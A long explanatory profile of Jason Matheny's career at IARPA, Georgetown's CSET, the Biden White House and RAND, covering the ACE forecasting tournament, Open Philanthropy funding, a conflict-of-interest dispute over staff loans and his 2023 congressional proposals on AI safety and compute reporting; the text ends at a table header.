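# Jason Matheny's career at IARPA, CSET, the White House and RAND

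## How did Matheny enter government, and what did he do at IARPA?

Jason Matheny is an American economist who moved from public health into national security. Since July 2022 he has led RAND, a nonprofit research organization that works largely for the US government. Before that he served in the Biden White House, founded a think tank at Georgetown University and ran the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies.

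| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| Before 2009 | Public health work, including HIV prevention in India; posts at the World Bank, the Center for Biosecurity, Princeton, Oxford and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins |
| 2009–2015 | IARPA: program manager, associate office director, then head of the Office for Anticipating Surprise |
| August 2015–August 2018 | Director of IARPA |
| 2019–2021 | Founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University |
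| March 2021–June 2022 | Technology and national security posts in the White House |
| Since July 2022 | President and chief executive of RAND |

Biographies disagree about when Matheny left IARPA, but the official announcement suggests August 2018. On August 14, Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, named Stacey Dixon as IARPA's next director and thanked Matheny, who was leaving at the end of a three-year term. Intelligence Community News' *Stacey Dixon to be next director of IARPA* reproduces the announcement, and Nextgov's *IARPA Gets a New Director* (2018) gives the same account.

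### From malaria to engineered viruses

Matheny went to the University of Chicago intending to become an architect. The World Bank's *World Development Report* for 1993 changed his mind. It compared health measures by how much healthy life each one bought per dollar. In a talk to effective altruists, Matheny (2017) recalled learning from it that one could save a life for less than about $1,000, and that the best measures did vastly more good per dollar than the worst. (Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with given resources, and many give priority to catastrophic risks.) He went into global health and spent several years working on malaria, tuberculosis and HIV, mostly in South Asia.

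In 2002, Matheny was working on an HIV prevention program in India when scientists announced that they had built poliovirus from scratch. Polio had a vaccine, so he worried more about the method. Someone might use it to rebuild smallpox, which some of his colleagues had spent decades eradicating, or the 1918 influenza, or to make something worse than either. He read what he could find on biotechnology and risk, and kept seeing the name of Andrew Marshall, director of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies security problems decades ahead. According to RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), Matheny emailed Marshall without knowing whether he had the right address, and Marshall wrote back and invited him to meet in Washington. That was his introduction to national security circles. RAND published the story to introduce its new chief executive, so it is probably somewhat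 polished, but it fits what he said in 2017.

The same worry led him to the Future of Humanity Institute, a group at Oxford around the philosopher Nick Bostrom that studied threats to humanity's survival. Around this time he was also a doctoral student in health economics at Johns Hopkins, and he applied the World Bank's kind of accounting to human extinction. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, argued that the probability of extinction this century may be very low, but that preventing it could still have a high expected value because it would save the value of all future human lives. His example was defense against asteroids. The Lifeboat Foundation, on whose advisory board he sat, gives the result as about $2.50 per life-year saved, on rather pessimistic assumptions. The figure is that low because it counts people who do not exist yet. Counting only people now alive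 would spread the same cost over far fewer life-years, so the cost of each would be much higher.

Matheny joined IARPA in 2009. Eight years later, he told a sympathetic audience that he hadn't thought he was especially good at research on these risks, and that Bostrom and others were better. He had asked himself "how could I deliver more funding to people who were smarter than me?", and his answer was a government research budget. RAND's profile gives a narrower motive, that he went to develop better ways of detecting biological weapons. The programs he then managed were mostly about forecasting, although one involved monitoring for disease outbreaks.

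### How IARPA picks research, and drops it

IARPA dates from 2006 and is modeled on DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It looks for inventors outside government, in universities and companies. Its key staff are program managers, specialists who each design a research program, choose whom to fund and control tens of millions of dollars. Many are in their thirties, and they usually stay no more than five years.

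In Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future*, an interview he gave after taking over RAND, Matheny described how IARPA chooses and runs its programs. A prospective program manager pitches an idea to an office director and then through further rounds of review, a process he likened to a dissertation defense crossed with a pitch to a venture capitalist. The idea has to be hard, with odds of success probably between 5 and 50 percent. If IARPA approves it, several teams work on the same problem in parallel, against the same metrics, and each year the agency usually ends funding for teams that are not succeeding. An outside body grades the work, typically a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), which is a research body that an outside organization runs for a government sponsor. In 2017 Matheny said that IARPA spent a quarter of its program money on testing and evaluation.

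Every pitch has to answer the Heilmeier questions, which take their name from a 1970s director of DARPA. What are you trying to do? How do people do it today, and what are the limits? What is new in your approach, and who cares? What are the risks, the cost and the timetable, and what are the midterm and final exams? All of these concern whether a technology will work. Under Matheny, IARPA added questions about what happens if it does:

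- How long would a major rival need to weaponize the technology after learning of it? How long would a terrorist group with al-Qaeda's resources need?
- If somebody leaks, steals or copies it, will we regret having developed it? What advantage of moving first would last?
- How could foreign intelligence services misread the program, and how could we reduce that risk?
- Can we develop defenses before the offensive capability, or alongside it?
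- Can we make the technology harder to steal, copy and mass-produce?
- What exercises, with people playing the adversary, would help to answer all this, and whose opinion would you respect?

Matheny reasoned that governments overrate their own secrecy, so he suggested assuming at least a 10 percent chance that a rival steals even a classified technology. The additions look sensible and follow directly from his worry about synthetic viruses. Their effect is harder to judge, because Matheny gave Statecraft no example of a program that they stopped or redesigned, though any such example might well be secret. He also named a question missing from the standard list: would this work get done anyway?

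### The ACE tournament

Matheny's best-known work at the agency was Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a geopolitical forecasting program that ran from June 2010 to June 2015. His interest came from *Expert Political Judgment*, a 2005 book in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock examined about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts and found that they had trouble beating even simple statistical models. Matheny thought it odd that governments fought trillion-dollar wars based on such judgments but spent so little on improving them. He set up a forecasting tournament rather than back one remedy. In such a tournament, people or methods assign probabilities to future events and are scored once the outcomes are known.

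The intelligence agencies supplied roughly 100 questions a year, each with a definite answer and usually a deadline. One asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 1, 2012. Others dealt with oil prices, or with clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea. Five research teams recruited their own forecasters, thousands in all, who could revise their answers until a question closed. Each team chose how to combine its forecasters' answers and sent the resulting forecasts to an independent evaluator every day. According to the government's case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, the aim was to improve on the plain average of a control group's forecasts by more than 50 percent.

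The measure was the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a probability forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and it happens. Their scores are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.087. Averaging the forecasts first gives 0.733, which scores 0.071. The improvement always equals the variance of the forecasts, so the crowd's average beats its typical member by the most when members disagree. The third person still beat the crowd, but nobody knew beforehand who that would be, and Matheny told Statecraft that relying on a single star forecaster worked badly even with the best individual in a given field.

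Matheny told Harbert in *IARPA's New Director Wants You to Surprise Him* that ACE drew more than 20,000 people and over 2 million judgments. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) reported in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the project's best method outperformed the control group's average by 60 percent and the other teams by 40 percent. The case study gives a figure of about 70 percent over the benchmark, and AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives 60 percent for the first year and 78 percent for the second. The differences seem to come mostly from the choice of year, and all of these figures exceed IARPA's target.

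The project was an experiment as well as a tournament entry. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that the first year began with 2,246 participants, who were randomly assigned to different conditions. The conditions varied in whether people got about 45 minutes of training in probability and whether they worked alone or in teams. Participants received $150 for the year, regardless of accuracy. Both training and teamwork helped. After the first year the researchers took the top 2 percent, 60 people whom they called superforecasters, and put them in five teams of twelve. The superforecasters didn't slip back in the second year, though they should have if luck had put them at the top. Mellers and colleagues score both the event and its absence, so their scale runs from 0 (best) to 2. Superforecasters averaged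 0.25 in the first week of a question, slightly better than the 0.26 that untrained people working alone averaged in the last week, when most of the news was already in.

Statistical methods probably contributed more to the team's accuracy than superforecasters did, though the superforecasters became better known. Tetlock and colleagues credit recruitment, training and better working conditions with improvements of roughly 10 percent each, and the aggregation algorithms with a further 35 percent over a plain average. The algorithms gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then moved the result further from 50/50. If several people reach 0.7 from different evidence, their combined evidence justifies more confidence than any of them has alone. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock says that the team's method turned 0.7 into roughly 0.85. Squaring the odds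 has about that effect, turning 7 to 3 into 49 to 9, or 0.845. In the example above, the same operation raises 0.733 to 0.883 and cuts the score from 0.071 to 0.014. If the event had not happened, the score would have worsened from 0.54 to 0.78. Tetlock admits that the method did "occasionally crash and burn".

The psychological findings are less certain than the overall win. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a later reanalysis of the same data, estimates each person's underlying ability and disputes what Mellers and colleagues concluded about teams and training, arguing that they did not control for some variation due to method. That objection does not affect the score of the combined forecasts, which an independent evaluator tracked.

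The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2015) credits Matheny with conceiving, developing and managing ACE. Tetlock says that the project was "very much due to the work of" Matheny and that IARPA funded it on a scale Tetlock had never known. But Matheny did not run it alone or to the end. Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of 'Superforecasters'* names Steven Rieber as the program's manager at IARPA, and Rieber says that nobody there expected superforecasters to emerge. Matheny can most fairly be credited with the contest, its rules and its funding, and Tetlock, Mellers and their statisticians with the winning methods.

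### Did amateurs beat the spies by 30 percent?

The data support a less dramatic conclusion than a popular account of ACE, which holds that superforecasters using only public information were 30 percent more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. That account goes back to a November 2013 *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, who cited a participant in the project.

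Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the winning team, write that IARPA compared the Good Judgment Project's best algorithm with a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies. The algorithm pooled forecasts from ordinary forecasters and superforecasters, while the market had analysts with clearances trading on outcomes. Over 139 questions between fall 2013 and early summer 2014, the algorithm was 34.7 percent more accurate. They add that nobody has data comparing an individual superforecaster with an individual analyst. Fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius published, so his figure must have had some other basis, and they don't know what it was.

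The comparison also doesn't separate the forecasters' skill from the method used to combine their forecasts. The research consultancy Arb reviewed the studies in a forum post, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022). It pointed out that the Good Judgment Project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, while the simple average of the project's forecasts did notably worse. So at least part of the 34.7 percent came from combining forecasts cleverly and comparing the result with a market that had few traders. IARPA's researchers also picked the winning algorithm after seeing the results, though they replied that several others came within 2 percent of it.

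The result still reflects somewhat poorly on the analysts, whose market only matched the other's accuracy even though they had classified information. But it is an imperfect test of expertise because, as a commenter on the Arb post observed, an analyst who specializes in the Horn of Africa may have been betting on the ruble for fun. Matheny's own account was less precise than the study. The Cipher Brief reports that he described a contest between two prediction markets, with "many cases" in which the people without clearances were substantially more accurate. That may be true, but overall the two markets performed about equally well.

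Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, found the agencies' internal prediction market significantly more accurate than the written reports analysts normally produce. Because the reports use words like "likely" instead of numbers, five analysts read them and supplied probabilities. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, answered that the accuracy of these estimates depended heavily on the reader. Analysts whose own forecasts were more accurate also drew more accurate forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two sets of average Brier scores. The study may therefore have measured the analysts' forecasting skill more than the accuracy of the reports. Stastny and Lehner have replied, and the question seems unresolved.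 ACE does establish that geopolitical forecasts can be scored, and that weighting and sharpening a crowd's forecasts works better than simply averaging them.

### His own programs and his agency's

Matheny himself also managed Open Source Indicators, Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition, and Forecasting Science and Technology (ForeST), according to ODNI's announcement of his appointment as director. Open Source Indicators searched public data for early signs of unrest and epidemics. Matheny told Harbert that one of its teams was the first to notify US health officials of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. ForeST applied the ACE approach to technical milestones, such as which supercomputer would be ranked the world's fastest by a given date. About 15,000 people forecast around 1,000 milestones over two years. Matheny says that the crowd significantly outperformed both statistical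 trend forecasts and small groups of experts, but he does not say by how much, and outsiders have not examined ForeST as closely as ACE.

From August 2015 Matheny supervised the work of others. The program closest to his old worry was Fun GCAT (Functional Genomic and Computational Assessment of Threats), which develops ways to screen the sequences customers enter into DNA synthesizers and distinguish dangerous ones from safe ones. The biologist John Julias ran it, with a budget of more than $50 million, while Matheny led the agency that backed it. In his 2017 talk, which was mostly career advice, Matheny used the program to show how much money a program manager controls. He also wanted more prize contests open to anyone, because many people with good ideas don't know how to bid for a federal contract. One speech-recognition contest had cost only $110,000 in prizes.

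Matheny said in 2017 that IARPA had co-led the White House's 2016 national strategic plan for AI research and development. He also said the agency had led White House groups on the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology and had advised the National Security Council. These are his own statements about an agency he was then running, and they don't show how much he personally contributed to the plan. When he left, Coats praised him for raising IARPA's public profile and improving its outreach within the intelligence community.

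The forecasting work lasted better outside the US intelligence agencies than inside them. In April 2017, IARPA (2017) announced the release of the Good Judgment team's data, millions of forecasts that anyone can reanalyze. Thousands of analysts inside the agencies used crowd forecasting tools between about 2009 and 2019, and working-level staff liked seeing what colleagues thought and why. But use of the tools faded, and Matheny told Statecraft that he knew of no comparable activity still going on in the US agencies. He blamed the lack of a protected budget and of senior support, because managers have little reason to maintain a system that grades them and almost everybody would rather evaluate their own work. RAND, which Matheny now leads, has a Forecasting Initiative. The British intelligence agencies also took up the idea, with a platform called Cosmic Bazaar that was prompted by IARPA's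 effort.

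## What did he build at Georgetown, and what did he do in the White House?

In January 2019, about five months after Matheny left IARPA, Open Philanthropy recommended a five-year, $55 million grant to Georgetown University to launch a think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), with Matheny as founding director. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its funds from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

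In Georgetown University's launch announcement, *Largest US Center on Artificial Intelligence and Policy Comes to Georgetown*, Matheny says that demand for policy analysis of AI "has grown much faster than the supply". He adds that technologists and policymakers don't always consider the details of each other's fields. CSET would therefore start with AI and move on to other technologies later. The word "largest" seems to be based on the size of the grant, since the center had barely opened.

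Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes a more specific worry. It draws on *Technology Roulette*, a report by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, to argue that national security officials often focus too much on technological superiority, which is not the same as security. A country that is ahead of its rivals can still have accidents or suffer what Danzig calls emergent effects, which arise from a whole system although no single part would reveal them. His example is the First World War. Open Philanthropy thought that some of the most important risks from advanced AI were of these kinds, including arms races and pressure to strike first, and that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make them much worse. It hoped that better-advised officials would take such risks seriously.

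Open Philanthropy also made the grant partly because of its confidence in Matheny. It took confidential references from people in defense, intelligence and policymaking, and concluded that they respected him. It also believed that he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money, and cited his years in global health. It wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. It also worried that it might be too early to give useful advice about such a poorly understood technology, and that the center might bring on premature and harmful regulation by drawing attention to AI.

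Matheny hired several people with government experience. Dewey Murdick, who ran data science, had been a program manager at IARPA. William Hannas had been the lead analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA's center for open sources. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had worked for Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing. Ben Buchanan, who taught at Georgetown, worked on cybersecurity and statecraft. In Schneider's *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future*, an interview from his time at RAND, Matheny says he looks for people who are kind as well as brilliant and hardworking. He quotes a Washington saying, "personnel is policy", and says that most of the variation in how projects turn out depends on who works on them.

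### Was it $55 million, $97 million or $102 million?

All three figures are defensible. Open Philanthropy's pages list three grants to CSET totaling $101.92 million: the original $55 million, $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million in August 2021. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) gives $97 million between 2019 and 2021. That is probably the founding grant plus a $42 million increase that CSET announced in August 2021, when it put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million. The difference of about $5 million between the $101.92 million and $97 million totals has no obvious explanation.

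The $97 million is the total Open Philanthropy had promised by 2021, and the center had until 2025 to spend it. The listed grants came to $63 million when Matheny left for the White House in March 2021. The foundation had said that his departure would force a rethink, but it made the August grant five months after he left, when Murdick was in charge. It evidently decided that CSET could manage without its founder, which is fairly good evidence that Matheny had built an institution and not just a platform for himself.

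Other donors contributed little by comparison. The largest traceable sum from one of them is $2 million for CSET's CyberAI program, recorded in the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* and dated November 2019.

### Reports, testimony and a commission

CSET grew quickly, and by August 2021 it had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports. Murdick credited the way Open Philanthropy funded it. Most think tanks depend on project grants, each with its own deliverables, whereas CSET's researchers could choose the topics they thought most important and draw on large datasets. The center planned to spend its first two years studying how AI affects national competitiveness, flows of talent and knowledge, and other technologies, according to EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*.

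The work on talent led CSET into immigration policy, and CSET sent the Department of Homeland Security a formal comment on admitting foreign students for a fixed period. Matheny also testified to the House Budget Committee at a hearing on AI and the workforce, and joined Senators Rob Portman and Dick Durbin in arguing that Congress must be able to function when members cannot meet in person. CSET's *Jason Matheny* lists all three.

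As evidence of its influence on policy, CSET pointed to citations of its research in reports by the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the Congressional Research Service and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The citations show that people close to policymaking read the research, but they don't connect a particular study to a particular decision.

The last of them is also less independent than it looks, because Matheny sat on the commission. Congress created it in 2018, and it delivered its recommendations on AI and national security in early March 2021, just as he was joining the White House. He was therefore in a position to act on them almost at once. But the commissioners made their recommendations jointly, so it is hard to say which ones he influenced.

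CSET's effect on government is easier to see in its alumni. One goal of its founding grant was to prepare people for "key roles within the policy community". By August 2021, former staff were working at the National Security Council, at the Office of Science and Technology Policy and in Congress, and current staff held fellowships in the legislative and executive branches. Matheny became the most senior CSET alumnus in government.

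### Three titles, few fingerprints

The appointment became public on March 8, 2021, when CSET tweeted it. Nextgov's *Biden’s Latest Tech Appointments* (2021) lists the titles, which he held simultaneously:

- Deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security. This is a rank on the president's staff.
- Deputy director for national security at the White House science office, formally the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). It gives the president scientific and technical advice.
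- Coordinator for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC), where the president's staff bring the departments together on foreign and defense policy.

The combination makes sense for someone whose job was to connect scientific advice to security decisions. CSET's *Former IARPA Head Lands Three New White House Tech Roles* also mentions his earlier service on White House committees on AI, biosecurity, high-performance computing and quantum science. According to Georgetown, he had co-chaired the task force that wrote the 2016 national plan for AI research, which gives him a more definite role in the plan than his own remarks about IARPA's part do.

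It is much harder to say what he did under his three White House titles. *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), which accompanied his appearance before a congressional committee, credits him with having "led White House policy on technology and national security". RAND (2022) used nearly the same words when it announced his appointment there, but neither source names a policy. CSET's *OSTP Offering Glimpse Into Biden-Era Research Security Policy* (2021) reports that in his first weeks he was due to give a talk for OSTP on science and technology issues involving China. Little else that he did under his own name is public.

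Matheny's most plausible link to a finished policy is in quantum computing. President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 10, which deals with American leadership in quantum computing and the threat it poses to encryption, on May 4, 2022, while Matheny was still in office. Both of his offices were responsible for the subject. But any account of who wrote the memorandum would have to start with specialists like Tahan, who worked on quantum policy at OSTP from 2020 to 2024 and lists it among that period's national strategy documents. Matheny probably had some part in it, but how large a part is unknown.

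Matheny left the White House before Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes American chip factories, in August 2022 and his main executive order on AI in October 2023. He may well have worked on early versions of the chip policies. He went into national security because he was worried about biosecurity, but no published policy on it from his fifteen months in the White House carries his name.

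A claim that Matheny shaped a particular Biden policy, whether meant as praise or as an accusation, therefore needs evidence beyond his job titles. He may still have done a lot. White House staff write memos, some of them classified, for other people to sign, and the departments issue most of the rules. Matheny told Schneider that the NSC had even more processes than IARPA did.

### Borrowing Ben Buchanan

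The best-documented thing Matheny did in the White House was to hire Buchanan, by then director of CSET's CyberAI project, to help the administration craft its AI policies. The Washington Examiner reported the hire on April 17, 2026, based on documents it obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

He used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), a 1970 law that lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, state and local governments and some nonprofits. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the government's personnel office, explains how this works. The agency and the home employer sign a written agreement for up to two years, which they can extend by two more. The borrowed person keeps a job to go back to. The two sides negotiate whether the agency pays all, some or none of the cost. The personnel office doesn't have to approve or see the agreement.

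In Buchanan's case, Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month, so taxpayers bore the cost. The crudest version of the complaint, that a billionaire was paying a White House official's wages, is therefore wrong about him, though it may be true of other IPA agreements.

Like Matheny, the national AI director and a head of the Justice Department's civil rights division joined the Biden administration on loan. Borrowed staff made up less than 1 percent of the civilian workforce at the four agencies that GAO, Congress's audit office, examined in *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022). They are much more common at the National Science Foundation, where they filled nearly one in eight full-time positions in 2022, according to *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024).

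Cui and colleagues mostly defend the practice, because the government struggles to recruit technical experts in any other way. They worry more about borrowed leaders than borrowed researchers, since a leader with a second employer may be less accountable to the president. They worry less about tenured professors, whose university jobs are secure. It's not clear that Buchanan had that security, since his title at Georgetown in 2019 was assistant teaching professor.

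### The conflict-of-interest charge

The Examiner's case centers on Moskovitz, whose foundation supplied nearly all of CSET's money. He was also a major investor in the AI company Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, about when Matheny and Buchanan entered government. Buchanan then helped to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the export controls. The Examiner says some people call the arrangement a conflict of interest, but concedes that ties to CSET do not prove that its donors dictated anyone's views.

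Buchanan replied that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He said that he had taken leave from his professorship and that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner also asked RAND for a comment from Matheny but did not print one.

Buchanan may be right about the rules, but that doesn't answer the critics, who object that a rich donor's priorities can enter government legally. Under federal conflict-of-interest law, as the personnel office summarizes it, borrowed staff may not take part in a matter in which they, their family or an organization they are connected with has a financial interest. Georgetown had no evident financial stake in chip exports. Moskovitz might have had one through Anthropic, but he was a donor to Buchanan's employer, and the rule as summarized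 doesn't obviously cover a donor's interests.

The dates weaken the suggestion that Anthropic's interests were behind the chip controls. Open Philanthropy founded CSET, and published its reasons, two years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. An American AI company does stand to gain if Chinese rivals cannot buy the best chips, but Anthropic's appeal to the Trump administration to keep the controls came in 2025, more than two years after they began, and is poor evidence about who wanted them in 2022. The controls also fit poorly with Open Philanthropy's warning, in its founding grant, against caring too much about technological superiority. If the donor had been dictating policy through CSET, it would presumably have asked for something closer to what it had written.

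Matheny's own connection to the controls is weaker still. The administration announced them on October 7, 2022, after a partial disclosure in September that leading American designers such as Nvidia and AMD could no longer sell China their high-end AI chips, according to CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*. Matheny had started at RAND on July 5. Rules of this size take months to prepare, so he could have worked on them, but nobody has produced a document showing that he did. His established connection is that he hired Buchanan, whom the news site Semafor, quoted in the Examiner, called one of the controls' key architects. Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, gives the title of architect to Jake Sullivan, the national security advisor.

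The Examiner also confuses two rules. After describing Buchanan's work on the October 2022 China controls, it says that the Trump administration "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports". The rule that the administration dropped in May 2025 was the AI diffusion rule, a separate measure that Biden's Commerce Department had issued that January to limit chip exports to most of the world.

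Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, had raised the broader complaint two years before the Examiner's story. In July 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Departments of Commerce and Transportation, demanding lists of their borrowed staff and copies of the agreements. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, he claimed that large AI companies were influencing Biden's policy "from the inside" to advance an anti-competitive agenda, and that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of fellows at the NSC and elsewhere.

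The letters have less to do with Matheny than later coverage implies. They concern the staff who carried out the executive order of October 2023, and by then he had been at RAND for more than a year. The letter to the Commerce Department (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) names neither Matheny nor Buchanan. Its evidence that Moskovitz was paying salaries is an article in the *New York Post*. It also says that borrowing staff lets agencies obtain talent "at no cost", which is true of some agreements but was not true of Buchanan's.

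Cruz had a better point about secrecy. Congress's auditors had already found that the personnel office lacked complete data on who was on loan and where. They recommended a process for collecting it, but the office disagreed with the recommendation. The terms of Buchanan's loan became public only because a newspaper asked for the documents years after he took the job.

In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, into his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. That doesn't resolve the question about hiring. Matheny filled an influential post with Buchanan, a colleague from the think tank he had just been running, and the think tank's main funder had hoped from the start to see its staff in government. Buchanan may have been the best candidate, but nothing published so far shows whether Matheny considered anyone else.

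## What has he done at RAND, and why is it disputed?

RAND's trustees chose Matheny from more than 200 candidates, and he became its sixth president in July 2022. RAND was about 75 years old and far larger than CSET, which he had founded. When Schneider interviewed him a year later, RAND had nearly 2,000 employees and annual revenue of more than $350 million.

Much of RAND's work is for the military. RAND runs four federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which produce only studies and analysis:

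- Project Air Force, which dates from 1946
- the Arroyo Center, for the Army
- the National Defense Research Institute, for the defense secretary's office, the Joint Staff, the Navy and the Marine Corps, among others
- the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, for the Department of Homeland Security

An organization that depends on government contracts has an obvious problem with independence. Matheny told Schneider that the sponsor owns the question because it pays for the work, but RAND owns the results and takes no direction on them. He said RAND often tells sponsors they are asking the wrong question, and persuades them to reframe it maybe a third of the time. RAND's control over its results is sensible protection against an official who wants a particular finding. It does less to protect the choice of topics, since a funder can shape a research program by paying for some questions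 and not others.

### The new programs

Matheny arrived with three priorities: making democracies more competitive, preventing technological disaster, and countering what RAND calls Truth Decay, the shrinking role of facts and analysis in public life. He also wanted RAND to know China as well as it had once known the Soviet Union.

His main example of technological danger was synthesized viruses, the threat that had drawn him into national security. In the profile that RAND published in August 2022, he put the cost of synthesizing a new virus at $100,000 and the cost of developing a vaccine at more than $1 billion, a ratio of 10,000 to 1 in favor of the attacker. The two costs aren't quite comparable, because a synthesized virus is not yet a weapon, but even if the ratio is 100 times too high, the defender still pays 100 times as much as the attacker.

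He told the same interviewer that he hoped to be remembered for "reducing the risk of human extinction by .00000001 percent or greater". He was presumably half joking. A reduction of one chance in ten billion would save less than one life on average among the roughly eight billion people now alive. The ambition is large only if one also counts future generations, as Matheny did in his 2007 paper on extinction.

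The changes easiest to trace to Matheny are the ones he funded with money he controlled, including a technology policy training program, a research fund for emerging technology and a China center. When RAND advertised its Technology and Security Policy Fellowship in 2023, he told Schneider that fellows would choose how to spend about 80 percent of their time and do policy analysis for officials in the other 20 percent. That is an unusual amount of freedom for a contract research organization, and similar to what CSET's researchers had.

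By March 2026 most of this work belonged to a division called Global and Emerging Risks. RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026) lists its parts: the Center for AI, Security, and Technology, the Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence, the China Research Center, the Forecasting Initiative and a group that studies decisions under deep uncertainty. Chorev, its new head, was previously a senior planner at the State Department. RAND (2026) announced that January that his predecessor, Jim Mitre, had become its chief research officer, in charge of all its research in the United States. Matheny has therefore made the new field an important part of RAND.

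*Infinite Potential* (Sytsma and colleagues, 2026) describes 26 tabletop games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. The games presented crises caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than existing safety nets could cope, and the researchers concluded that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

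The games are useful for finding out which powers and plans officials want to use but don't have. They are not forecasts, because the scenario supplies the crisis, and a player who worries about mass unemployment is partly reacting to the script. Matheny thinks highly of the method. He told Schneider that he once asked Andrew Marshall, who had worked at RAND before joining the Pentagon, what RAND's most important methodological innovation was. Marshall chose war games over game theory and deterrence theory, because they got decision makers to notice their own unrealistic assumptions.

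### What he asked Congress for

Matheny testified to Congress at least three times between March and June 2023, mostly about AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, his April testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Matheny (2023) said that what kept him up at night was the use of AI to develop cyberweapons and bioweapons for which there are no reliable defenses. He thought these weapons would most likely be developed with a model stolen from the United States or built with American technology and chips.

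In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) asked senators to consider a regulatory framework for AI and a system for tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what people use it for. He wanted more spending on biodefense because AI might help to design pathogens much worse than natural ones. He also wanted the government to bring in private-sector experts through short-term and part-time appointments, similar to the loan arrangement he had used in the White House to hire Ben Buchanan.

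His most detailed proposals came on June 22. Matheny (2023), in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, gave the House science committee five:

- Fund ambitious research on how to test AI systems before release, how to design agents that keep to a set of values in every situation, and how to build controls into chips that stop people from developing large models without safeguards.
- Use prize competitions to speed up safety research. He had favored prizes at IARPA too.
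- Ensure that developers assess risks before they train a model, and that they test its safety and attack it themselves before they release it.
- Give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards agency, enough money for its AI work.
- Require companies to report large computing clusters, training runs and models. Federal contracts should also require cloud providers and AI developers to check who their customers are, and require developers to protect their models from theft.

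He suggested that the reporting rule use thresholds of 1,000 AI chips, 10^26 operations and 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). If a chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what the best ones managed in 2023, then 10,000 chips would need more than nine months to perform 10^26 operations, and 1,000 chips would need about eight years. The rule would therefore have covered many clusters that could not plausibly carry out a reportable training run.

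Matheny argued that all this would be good for American industry. The country could lose its lead after a serious accident, he said, much as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power, and safety could become a selling point, as it had for aircraft and medicines. He also said that many AI firms were calling for oversight partly because "it's good for business", a motive their critics would hold against them.

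These were his views in 2023, and he may have changed them since, because AI has changed a great deal. His more recent statements in RAND's announcements are mostly about appointments. When Chorev took over the division in March 2026, Matheny made the general remark that Chorev would help decision makers deal with "the uncertainty of today's world".

### $46 million at his discretion

Open Philanthropy began giving to RAND within a year of Matheny's arrival. Its pages and those of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, list at least seven gifts totaling $46 million. Matheny had discretion over how to spend all of them. The first gift was for $5.5 million, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*.

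| Date | Amount | What Matheny chose to fund | Listed by |
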